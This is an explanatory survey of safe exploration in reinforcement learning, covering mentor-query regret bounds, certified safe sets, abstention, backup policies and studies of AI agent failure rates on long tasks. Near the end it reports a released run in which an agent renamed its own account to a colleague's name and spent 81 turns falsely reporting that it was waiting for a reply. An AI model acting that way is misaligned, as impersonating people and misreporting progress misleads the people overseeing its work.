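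Their proof splits regret into two parts. Action-based regret is what the agent loses because its action earns less immediate reward than the mentor's would in the same state. State-based regret is what it loses by being in worse states than the mentor's, even if it took the mentor's actions there. In the earlier run of 100 steps, where the agent takes b at step 10, one of its 91 points of regret is action-based. The other 90 are state-based, since the mentor's action would earn nothing in s₂ either. (The performance difference lemma, by contrast, assigns all 91 points to the action at step 10.)

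Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). With n = 1, a million steps, and constants and logarithms left out, this means:

- about 32,000 random questions, and about 1,000 more in unfamiliar states
- about 32 mistakes, each of which shifts the probabilities of the next states by at most 0.001
- a total shift of at most 0.032, so the agent loses at most about 3.2% of the reward, or 32,000.

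Regret and the number of questions are therefore both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For catastrophe alone, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). This falls more slowly than in the 2024 paper, but the agent asks fewer questions.

The exponent approaches 1 quickly as the number of dimensions grows, because the agent needs familiar states throughout an n-dimensional space. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms. Its third column applies to both the share of steps on which the agent asks a question and the average regret per step.

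| Dimensions (n) | Exponent of T | Share at a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A camera image has far more than 100 dimensions, so a useful guarantee would need a much more compact description of the state. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could also reduce the need to ask the mentor.

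Unlike Kosoy's result, this one does not need a finite list of hypotheses, but the agent only approaches the mentor's performance, not the best possible. Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, use a different kind of help. Their learner specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, a demonstration of what happens when that policy runs. In a large class of problems with traps, what they call active regret is of order √T over T steps, and the learner needs only about log T steps of roll-outs. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of about 1,000 and require about 14 steps of roll-outs.

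Those rates look far better, but they have two limitations. Plaut and colleagues point out that Maillard and colleagues, like Kosoy, assume a finite number of states, so a learner with enough time could ask about every state. A car, however, never meets exactly the same traffic twice. The bounds also contain a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case it makes both regret and roll-outs grow linearly with T.

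Local generalization has the drawback of ruling out abrupt changes in risk between similar states unless L is large. If an action is safe in one state and certainly fatal in another that is only 0.001 away, L must be at least 1,000. In the example with 32 mistakes, the bound on the total shift then rises from 0.032 to 32, which is useless for a probability. Plaut and colleagues reply that two situations with such different risks are not really similar, and that a good description of the state would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or L, but it does need to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones. They compare this measurement to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

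### Imitation that never stops asking

An agent that only has to imitate its mentor doesn't need states, rewards or distances. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) consider a demonstrator whose choices may depend on the entire history and may be random in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The environment and demonstrator never reset, even for training.

The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability. After each answer, it updates these probabilities and ranks the models by them. A model belongs to the top set if its probability is at least λ (α in the paper) times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any model in the top set gives that action, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

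For example, suppose the top set contains two models. One gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.4, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.1. If one model always went left and the other always went right, both minimums would be 0 and the imitator would certainly ask.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it, so if the demonstrator never takes a fatal action, neither does the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − λ/w, where w is the true model's prior probability. With w = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, that probability is at least 99%.

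Events that are merely rare are harder to control. When it asks with probability θ, the imitator can take an action with up to 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, because the demonstrator may also pick that action when asked. If θ were 0.01 on each of 1,000 steps, these factors could multiply to as much as 21,000. The probability of asking therefore has to fall over time. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

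|A|(24/w + 12)/λ³.

The imitator may still ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently.

Their main theorem uses this to bound the probability of any bad event within a given number of steps, if the true model stays in the top set. The bound for the imitator approaches 0 as the event's probability under the demonstrator approaches 0, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the same w and λ as before, the bound falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability is below about 10^(−346,000). The theorem shows that rare events stay rare in principle, but it gives no guarantee for an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a million runs.

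In a small test, the imitator did much better than the bound. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly fail to match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. About three in eight steps involved a client, so it asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

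The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be on the list of models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The designer also has to estimate w, and λ should be a few orders of magnitude smaller. The theorem about bad events assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. This assumption would fail if, for example, a client objected to recommendations because a machine made them.

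### Learning when to request a reset

Experiments have mostly studied an easier form of help, in which a person repairs the damage afterwards. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots that can get stuck in ways only a person can fix. For example, a robot may push an object off a table, and a person has to put it back. If the robot cannot call for help, someone has to watch it constantly.

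The PAINT method trains a classifier to predict whether a state is reversible. The robot requests a reset when it appears to be stuck. It also learns to avoid irreversible states, because their reward is lower than any the task offers. A person provides the classifier's training labels at each reset. Once the robot enters an irreversible state, every later state before the reset is also irreversible. A binary search can therefore find when the robot got stuck with few labels, about 17 for 100,000 steps.

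On difficult object-manipulation tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. One of those, Leave No Trace, requests help whenever the robot fails to return to its starting region, even if it could still recover.

Xie and colleagues also bound the loss from an imperfect classifier. If its output is never off by more than δ, the learned policy's value is within about 2δ/(1 − γ)² of the best possible, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a small penalty. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as it does for copying errors. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 10 out of a possible 100 requires δ to be below 0.0005 in every state.

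These results show that a robot can learn to recognise when it is stuck, but not that it would ask in time to prevent a failure. It still has to enter some irreversible states to learn what they look like, which is acceptable if the robot drops an object but not if it wrecks a drone. Earlier imitation experiments came closer to asking in advance. Cohen and colleagues describe several in which the learner hands over control when it predicts a large error or when several copies of it disagree. In one from 2021, the learner keeps asking until its estimated error falls well below the level that triggered the first question. This increases the number of questions but interrupts the person less often. All of these experiments used environments that restart.

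In later work, Plaut and colleagues prove a theoretical guarantee for asking a mentor before a failure, without relying on restarts. They say their 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must first construct a large set of representative policies.

### Whether the mentor is safe and answers in time

Every guarantee that compares the agent with its mentor is only as good as the mentor. An agent that perfectly copies an unsafe mentor has zero regret but is just as likely to cause a catastrophe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2024) write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

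In Kosoy's algorithm, an unsafe mentor can do more damage than its error rate suggests. The agent treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it, however small the probability. If the surviving hypotheses all allow for a mentor who takes the fatal action once in 1,000 steps, the agent treats that action as safe and may take it much more often than the mentor does. Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this problem because it copies probabilities, so an action the demonstrator rarely takes remains unlikely on any given step.

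A mentor may also be reliable only in some situations. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal can be trusted. The regret bound still holds only if the mentor's actions never lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one and the agent can avoid corrupt states with almost no loss of reward. Kosoy calls these requirements unrealistic for humans, because they assume a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. They exclude cases where people want an AI system's help to prevent a catastrophe they cannot prevent themselves.

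The mentor's availability is a separate problem. With n = 1 and a million steps, the 2025 algorithm queries the mentor about 33,000 times, ignoring constants. At ten seconds per answer, that is more than 90 hours of a person's time. The theory also assumes that each answer arrives before the agent has to act. A surgeon supervising a slow procedure might answer in time, but the backup driver of an autonomous car, another of Plaut and colleagues' examples, often has less than a second.

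In the simplified car example, waiting one step for a mentor's answer can cause a crash. At speed 4 with six free cells ahead, the car can just stop in time if it brakes on every step. If it asks for help and keeps its speed for one step while it waits, it moves four cells and has two left. Even if the mentor then correctly tells it to brake, it moves three cells on the next step and hits the obstacle. Braking while it waited would have kept it safe, but the agent must already know a safe action before the answer arrives.

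## Safe sets, abstention and backup policies

Several methods do without a mentor and rely on something the agent already knows to be safe. The agent may know a region in which it can move safely, or know that doing nothing is harmless, or it may have a complete backup policy, a safe policy that takes over when the learner's own action might be unsafe. Relying on such knowledge prevents failures during learning but limits what the agent can find out.

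### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, require an exploring agent to be able to get home. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring it home with probability at least δ. (Here δ is a probability of success, whereas in the earlier bounds it was a probability of failure.)

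This probability covers the agent's uncertainty about its environment as well as random events. If the agent knows that one of two doors leads home and the other into a trap, but not which is which, a way back exists, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it. The agent must therefore be able to follow the return policy without knowing which environment it is in.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe. They replace the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and subtract a penalty for the uncertainty. In their grid world, an agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the climb home being possible. In the averaged model, each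 attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying always gets home. In reality, retrying doesn't help if the cliff is too steep, so the probability of return is only 0.8. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the averaged model needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the estimated probability of return falls from 1 to 0.6. Because this estimate is below 0.8, the agent may reject policies that are δ-safe.

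A safety condition can improve exploration. On a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, a rover with a safety level of δ = 0.98 reduced the entropy of its beliefs about the terrain by 7,680 in 15,000 steps, and one with δ = 0.7 reduced it by 35,975. A rover with no safety condition reduced it by only 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater. However, δ applies to each plan separately and the rover replans after every step, so δ = 0.98 does not limit the risk over the whole run to 2%.

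### Growing a certified set

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) certify states as safe before the agent enters them. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not the safety value of each state, which must not fall below a threshold h. It starts in a small set of safe states, where it can travel freely from one to another and take noisy measurements of safety. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, turns these measurements into a range of plausible values for every state.

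The algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set if it passes three checks:

1. Its safety value must be at least h, given that values change by at most L per unit of distance.
2. The agent can reach it in one step from the current set.
3. The agent can get back to the current set through states that pass the first check.

As an example, a rover moves on six squares. The safety value is the firmness of the ground, which must be at least 0 and changes by at most 1 from one square to the next. A cliff separates the two rows. The rover can drop from any upper square to the one below, but it can climb back only by a ramp from B3 to A3.

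| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | A1 (start) | A2 (start) | A3 |
| Lower row | B1 | B2 | B3 (ramp to A3) |

Measurements show that the firmness of A1 and A2 is at least 1.5. Their neighbours must then have a firmness of at least 0.5, but B3 is two squares from A2 and could be as low as −0.5. The checks give:

| Square | Firm enough | One step away | Certified way back | Added |
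|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, to A2 | Yes |
| B1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B3 | Unknown | No | No | No |

B1 and B2 are themselves safe, but a rover that dropped onto either could leave only through B3, which might not hold it. The rover therefore drives to A3 and measures the ground there. If A3's firmness is at least 1.5, B3's must be at least 0.5, and B3 passes all three checks. Every square on the route from B1 through B2 and B3 to A3 is now certified, so the whole lower row joins the set at once. If the measurements guarantee a firmness of only 0.8 at A3, B3's could still be −0.2, so the rover must stay off the lower row even if all of it is firm.

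Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is again a probability of failure, the agent never enters a state whose value is below the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, it has also certified every state that it could safely reach by measuring to a chosen accuracy. It never explores safe states that it can reach only through unsafe ones, and it may fail to certify safe states whose values are too close to the threshold.

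In a simulation of a 120 m by 70 m area beside a Martian crater, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version without the return check soon reached a state with no safe path onwards, and one without the safety threshold drove over the crater's edge. The experiment used much narrower confidence ranges than the theorem requires, so the theorem does not cover this run.

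Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead and assume instead that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If an action has taken a drone to one state, the same action from a nearby starting state must take it close to the same place. Each recorded transition therefore narrows down the possible outcomes. A state joins the safe set when all the possible outcomes of some action there are in the set. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just high probability, if the transitions are deterministic and the smoothness constants are large enough. As with local generalization, abrupt changes are a problem, because the constants needed near a cliff edge would be so large that the agent could certify very little.

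### Declining to act

A certified set suits an agent that can choose where to go. A medical system, however, has to deal with whichever patient comes next, and may only be able to avoid a dangerous case by declining it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) models this as a bandit, a decision problem in which actions earn rewards but do not affect later inputs. On each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, meaning it follows an existing policy.

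Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs and is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input. An agent that abstains does not learn what committing would have earned. The problem has no states to get stuck in, but losing T on one step has a similar effect because the remaining steps cannot make up for it.

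The first impossibility result is that agents that explore without looking at the input can have infinite expected regret. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × (distance from the origin), and the probability that an input is further than R from the origin is 1/R for every R above 1. The average distance is then infinite, so an agent that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret from that step alone. Standard bandit algorithms do this because they begin by trying every action.

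The second result shows that caution doesn't help either. Every input is at distance T, and the reward for committing is either always 1 or always 1 − LT. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that never commits has a regret of 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that commits at least once has a regret of at least 999 in the second. As with the two environments whose fatal actions are swapped, the agent cannot tell the cases apart in advance, so its expected regret is about 500 or more in at least one of them.

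Liaw and Plaut therefore give an algorithm that experiments only near the origin. It abstains from every input further away than about ln T, which is 13.8 for a million steps. It divides the remaining region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that the reward there is negative. One bad experiment then costs at most about 13.8L, which a million steps can absorb. For n-dimensional inputs, the regret is at most of order

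(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. This is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but it can take a long time to become useful. With n = 1 and L + σ² = 1, and leaving out constants, the first term alone exceeds T until T is about 25 million. The second term is the reward the agent may give up by abstaining from unfamiliar inputs. In the example where the probability of a distance above R is 1/R, the agent would decline about 7% of inputs over a million steps.

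The guarantee also depends on losses shrinking relative to T as T grows. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed T. A loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly matters in a run of 100 million. A wrecked drone, however, stays wrecked no matter how long the run is. They suggest inescapable trap states as an alternative model. The guarantee further requires abstaining to be harmless, which it isn't for a car that has to brake immediately.

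### Information before commitment

An agent that always plays safe may never learn that a more rewarding action is also safe. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks whether such an agent can gather enough evidence in time. The controller must be safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and Saligrama measures its regret against a safe controller that knows the true model. The controller commits when it first takes an action that would leave it no safe continuation under some alternative model. It must gather the evidence to justify that action before taking it.

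One example is a device that is either healthy or worn. On each step, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u. A worn device loses u² of its heat margin, while a healthy one loses nothing. A sensor reads u plus noise on a worn device and only noise on a healthy one. The margin starts at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and T = 10,000.

On a healthy device, the best policy is full power on every step, which earns 10,000. A controller that must also protect a worn device can use 0.01 on every step, which earns 100 and uses up exactly the margin that a worn device would have. To earn more, it first needs evidence that the device is healthy. A step with command u provides only u²/2 nats of information (Kullback–Leibler divergence) about which device it is, so the total before the controller commits is at most 0.5, however long it waits.

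Suppose the controller may break a worn device with probability at most 1/T², or 1 in 100 million. Committing reliably on a healthy device would then take about 18 units of information. With 0.5 units, by the theorem, the controller can commit on a healthy device with probability at most about 3.5%, so its regret is at least about 9,500 out of 10,000. Saligrama shows that regret grows linearly with T for a fixed margin.

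The result is very different if the controller can repeat a safe experiment without using anything up. In another example, a car drives towards a wall, brakes as hard as it can and measures its deceleration. If the wall is 50 m away and the car can brake at 5 m/s² or more, an initial speed of 22.4 m/s is safe. If it measures a deceleration of 8 m/s², it can raise its speed to 28.3 m/s. Each test is safe and informative, and the car then returns to its starting point. Saligrama gives a controller for this problem with regret of order √(T log T) over T tests.

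### Handing over to a backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng's algorithm SAILR (2021) lets a learner act until its next action looks too risky, then hands control to a backup policy. An action counts as too risky if its advantage is above a threshold. The advantage is the expected cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy, minus the expected cost of following the backup policy immediately. In training, a takeover ends the episode, so the learner has a reason to avoid actions that cause one.

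Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that the designer has to set SAILR's takeover reward by hand. SAILR's guarantee also covers only the final policy, and only if takeovers become rare, which no formal condition ensures. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, also uses takeovers but calculates their reward, and it bounds regret over all of training.

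SOOPER works in a constrained Markov decision process, with a budget, d, for the expected discounted cost of an episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and following the backup policy from then on. The backup policy takes over if

(cost so far) + γᵗ × (pessimistic forecast) ≥ d,

and it keeps control for the rest of the episode. The forecast comes from a model that the agent learns from its own experience, with an extra charge on each step for the model's uncertainty.

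Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 7, with all costs discounted back to the start. The model predicts a further cost of 2 and adds 1.5 for uncertainty. The total is 10.5, so the backup policy takes over. After more episodes, the model adds only 0.4 for uncertainty in the same situation, so the total is 9.4 and the learner may proceed. The set of permitted policies grows as the model improves.

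### The absorbing state in planning

The agent improves its policy by practising in the learned model, where the same test applies. If an action fails the test, the model sends the agent to an absorbing state. The agent receives a single reward there, equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from that point, and 0 on every later step.

Suppose, leaving out discounting, that one route earns 20 before the backup policy takes over and earns another 30. In the planning model, this route is worth 50. The learner will prefer a route that stays within the budget and earns 60, but not one that earns 45. It needs no separate rule about costs to make this choice, because the budget affects only where actions lead. The constrained problem has become an ordinary one, in which any standard algorithm can maximise total reward. (Strictly, the state must include the time and the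 cost so far, as in Tennenholtz and colleagues' model, because the test depends on both.)

This absorbing state represents a safe handover, not a failure, so it needs no large penalty. With a reward of 0, the learner would value the first route at 20 and wrongly choose one that earns 25. Because the estimate is pessimistic, a policy earns at least as much on the real system as in a planning model with the true dynamics. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the learned model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect data that will widen its choices.

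### What SOOPER guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget d in every episode of training. An action passes the test only if the agent could hand over to the backup policy immediately afterwards and still expect to meet the budget. If the agent never hands over, the running cost itself stays below d.

The theorem assumes that the backup policy meets the budget under every model plausible at the start. It also requires Gaussian noise, known limits on how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs change, and a learned model whose stated uncertainty range contains the true values.

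The limit applies to an average, and discounting weakens it for late failures, just as it weakens penalties. Suppose a crash has a one-off cost of 1, the budget is 0.01, and γ = 0.99. A crash at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.0066, so a policy that always crashes at that step meets the budget.

Regret compares the learner in each of N episodes with the best policy that stays strictly within the budget. Wendl and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

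Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the most information that about N log N observations can provide about the dynamics. The bound covers both unnecessary handovers and plans based on an inaccurate model. It is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is plausible for very smooth dynamics but not for all. The proof also assumes that the backup policy is at least as safe as the optimal policy from every state. Otherwise, SOOPER may converge to a policy that is merely the best of those the backup policy can protect.

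The experiments started from backup policies trained in inaccurate simulators or on recorded data. On five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, each run with five random seeds, SOOPER met the cost limit throughout training. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also met the limit, including SAILR. It also stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task with 64 × 64 pixel images as input, and on a navigation task with a backup policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions.

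Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car on the real hardware, making 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Across five seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of the backup policy and met the cost limit throughout. These tests used ensembles of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, and nothing guarantees that such estimates are wide enough. The method also relies on resets between episodes, and the researchers list learning without resets, in a single run, as an open problem.

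### Limits on every step

Zuo and colleagues ask what a learner can achieve without a known safe policy. The learner need only know that some policy meets their limit on each action's average cost from the starting state. Their algorithm, SVAE, keeps every action that might still be safe and discards it once the evidence rules it out. Over K episodes, its regret relative to the best safe policy is at most of order

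√(|S||A|H × min(V, K × Var)) + |S|√(|A|H³ × min(K, C)) + |S|²|A|H²,

up to logarithmic factors. Var is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy, V is the variance the learner actually meets before its first unsafe action in each episode, and C measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions.

An action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 adds 1/0.1² = 100 to C. An action may also be unsafe because it sometimes leads to a state with no safe actions. If it does so with probability 0.01, and both actions in that state exceed the limit by 0.1, it adds 200/0.01 = 20,000. Rare dead ends are therefore much harder to find than actions that exceed the limit themselves. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound that increases with both Var and C, so no algorithm can avoid either source of regret in general.

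The learner breaks the limit while it learns. The total excess cost is at most of order

H√(|S||A|K) + |S|²|A|H².

With six states, two actions, H = 100 and a limit of 0.5, the bound is about 755,000 for 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is useless because the total cannot exceed 500,000. After a million episodes, the bound is about 1.1 million, or 2% of the possible maximum. If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least a fixed amount, the total grows only logarithmically with K.

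Saligrama notes that the lower bound on commitment does not apply to a budget for total violations. Such a budget lets the learner test actions near the boundary, which a strict limit on the probability of any violation would forbid.

### What each method must know beforehand

| Method | Advance knowledge | Guarantee while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Probabilities of possible environments | Each plan allows a return with a chosen probability |
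| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | Where actions lead, a safe starting set, smoothness of the safety value | No unsafe states, with high probability |
| Bıyık and colleagues | A safe starting set and the moves within it, smoothness of the transitions | A way back from every state entered |
| Liaw and Plaut | Abstaining is harmless; L, the noise level and T | Sublinear expected regret |
| Repeatable tests (Saligrama) | A safe test that returns to the same state, a safe initial setting | A low probability of any violation |
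| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A safe backup policy, smoothness and noise of the dynamics | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |
| SVAE (Zuo and colleagues) | The cost limit, and that some safe policy exists | Sublinear total violation, with high probability |

In Kosoy's two-state problem, an agent that knew a safe starting set and how to stay in it would already know that action a is safe, which is all there is to learn. In larger problems, a little advance knowledge can let the agent learn much more, as when a rover that starts with two squares known to be safe can eventually reach all six. But the agent may have no safe way to check what it has been told. If firmness can change by 2 per square instead of 1, measurements of 1.5 at A1 and A2 mean that firmness at A3 could be as low as −0.5. A rover that assumes a maximum change of 1 would drive there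 anyway. If it assumes 2 when the true maximum is 1, the same measurements are not enough for it to leave its first two squares.

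## Whether measured failures fit the absorbing model

If an agent makes a fatal error with a constant probability ε on each step, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 90% of short tasks should complete 81% of tasks twice as long. Benchmarks with tasks of different lengths can test this prediction. Even a good match would not establish that the errors were permanent, because a success rate does not show what happened after a mistake.

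### Is the error rate constant?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation METR, tests AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. A task's length is the time people take to do it, and an agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

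*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) fits an exponential curve to each of six agents' success rates, which METR had charted by task length. Each curve has one free parameter, a half-life equal to the agent's 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the agents, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which means a 1.2% chance of failure for every minute a person would need to do the task. Ord judged that these curves fit about as well as METR's own two-parameter curves, but made no formal statistical comparison.

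A constant failure rate implies that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons 4 to 6 times as long as 80% horizons.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which gives the success rate on tasks of length t as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. If κ = 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as t increases. Every agent had a κ below 1. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

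| κ | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 20% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. But which curve fits best is still uncertain. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

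It is also unclear whether the failure rate really falls as an agent works through a task. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1% per minute, and half are hard, with a rate of 5% per minute. The average success rate is 80% for 10-minute tasks, 50% for 60-minute tasks and 48% for 70-minute tasks. It therefore appears that 20% of agents fail in the first ten minutes, but only 3% of those still working after an hour fail in the next ten. The failure rate is constant within each task, and only appears to fall because nearly all the long tasks that agents complete are easy. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

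### Repeated runs and longer tasks

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can always produce a curve of the type METR uses if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the newer of METR's two data sets, 19 of the 20 models that Zhao examined meet this condition. Failure rates that rise during each task could also produce the same curves, so success rates alone cannot show that the failure rate falls during a task.

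Running the same task several times can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a 10-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 20-minute task, however much tasks differ in difficulty. If the rate rises during a task, both runs should succeed more often than that. Zhao's main estimates point to a rising rate for nine of the ten most capable agents in METR's newer data and all five in the older data. This result is fragile, because none of the ten newer agents shows a clear rise when the analysis includes only tasks whose length METR measured by timing people.

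The comparison also assumes that the first 10 minutes of a 20-minute task are no harder than a 10-minute task. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. A 48-step task began with the same 24 steps as a shorter one. In the first experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Squaring the 87% success rate on the short task predicts that 76% of the long runs would be correct after all 48 steps, but only 72% were correct after 24.

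With another model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b. The per-step error rate therefore depended on the length of the whole task, even on steps the model could do in the shorter task.

Errors also became more frequent during the 48-step runs on at least some problems. In the first experiment, the share of runs with every step right was about 50 percentage points below the minimum possible with a steady error rate. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Such a restart helps only if someone can supply a correct intermediate result. These experiments show that the error rate can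 rise during a run, but arithmetic chains are much simpler than METR's tasks, so the results don't establish that it rises in software engineering.

### Can the system recover?

An agent that makes errors on 0.5% of steps and never recovers completes n steps with probability 0.995ⁿ. So does an agent that makes errors on 5% of steps and immediately repairs nine out of ten of those errors. An exponential curve therefore doesn't show whether an agent can recover, and Ord treats it only as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

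A well-known argument about text generation has the same gap. Language models write one token at a time. If each token had an independent 1% chance of spoiling the answer for good, a model would get a 1,000-token answer right about once in 23,000 attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces these assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called such models "doomed" on one of his slides.

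Most errors need not spoil the answer. An odd word choice may be harmless, and a model that writes down a wrong intermediate result may later correct it. If 1% of tokens contain an error and 99% of those errors are harmless or corrected, the rate of fatal errors is 0.01% per token, and a 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time. Long outputs are still at risk, but only from harmful errors that go uncorrected.

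In one of Zhao's later experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote about 144 tokens for each step of a 24-step task, or roughly 3,500 in total. It usually got every step right, which would be practically impossible if each token had a 1% chance of a fatal error. It is unclear from the final answers whether the model makes few errors or corrects many.

Whether measured failures fit the absorbing model depends on what agents do after a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

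Wang and colleagues illustrate this with another released run, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent could have asked the right person at any time, so it was not in an absorbing state by the formal definition, even though it never recovered.

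The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run. If errors arrived at a constant rate and half of all runs failed, the median would be about 42%. Some of this difference may arise because a stuck agent makes its own run longer. A permanent fault does more harm the earlier it occurs. Returning the agents to their own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

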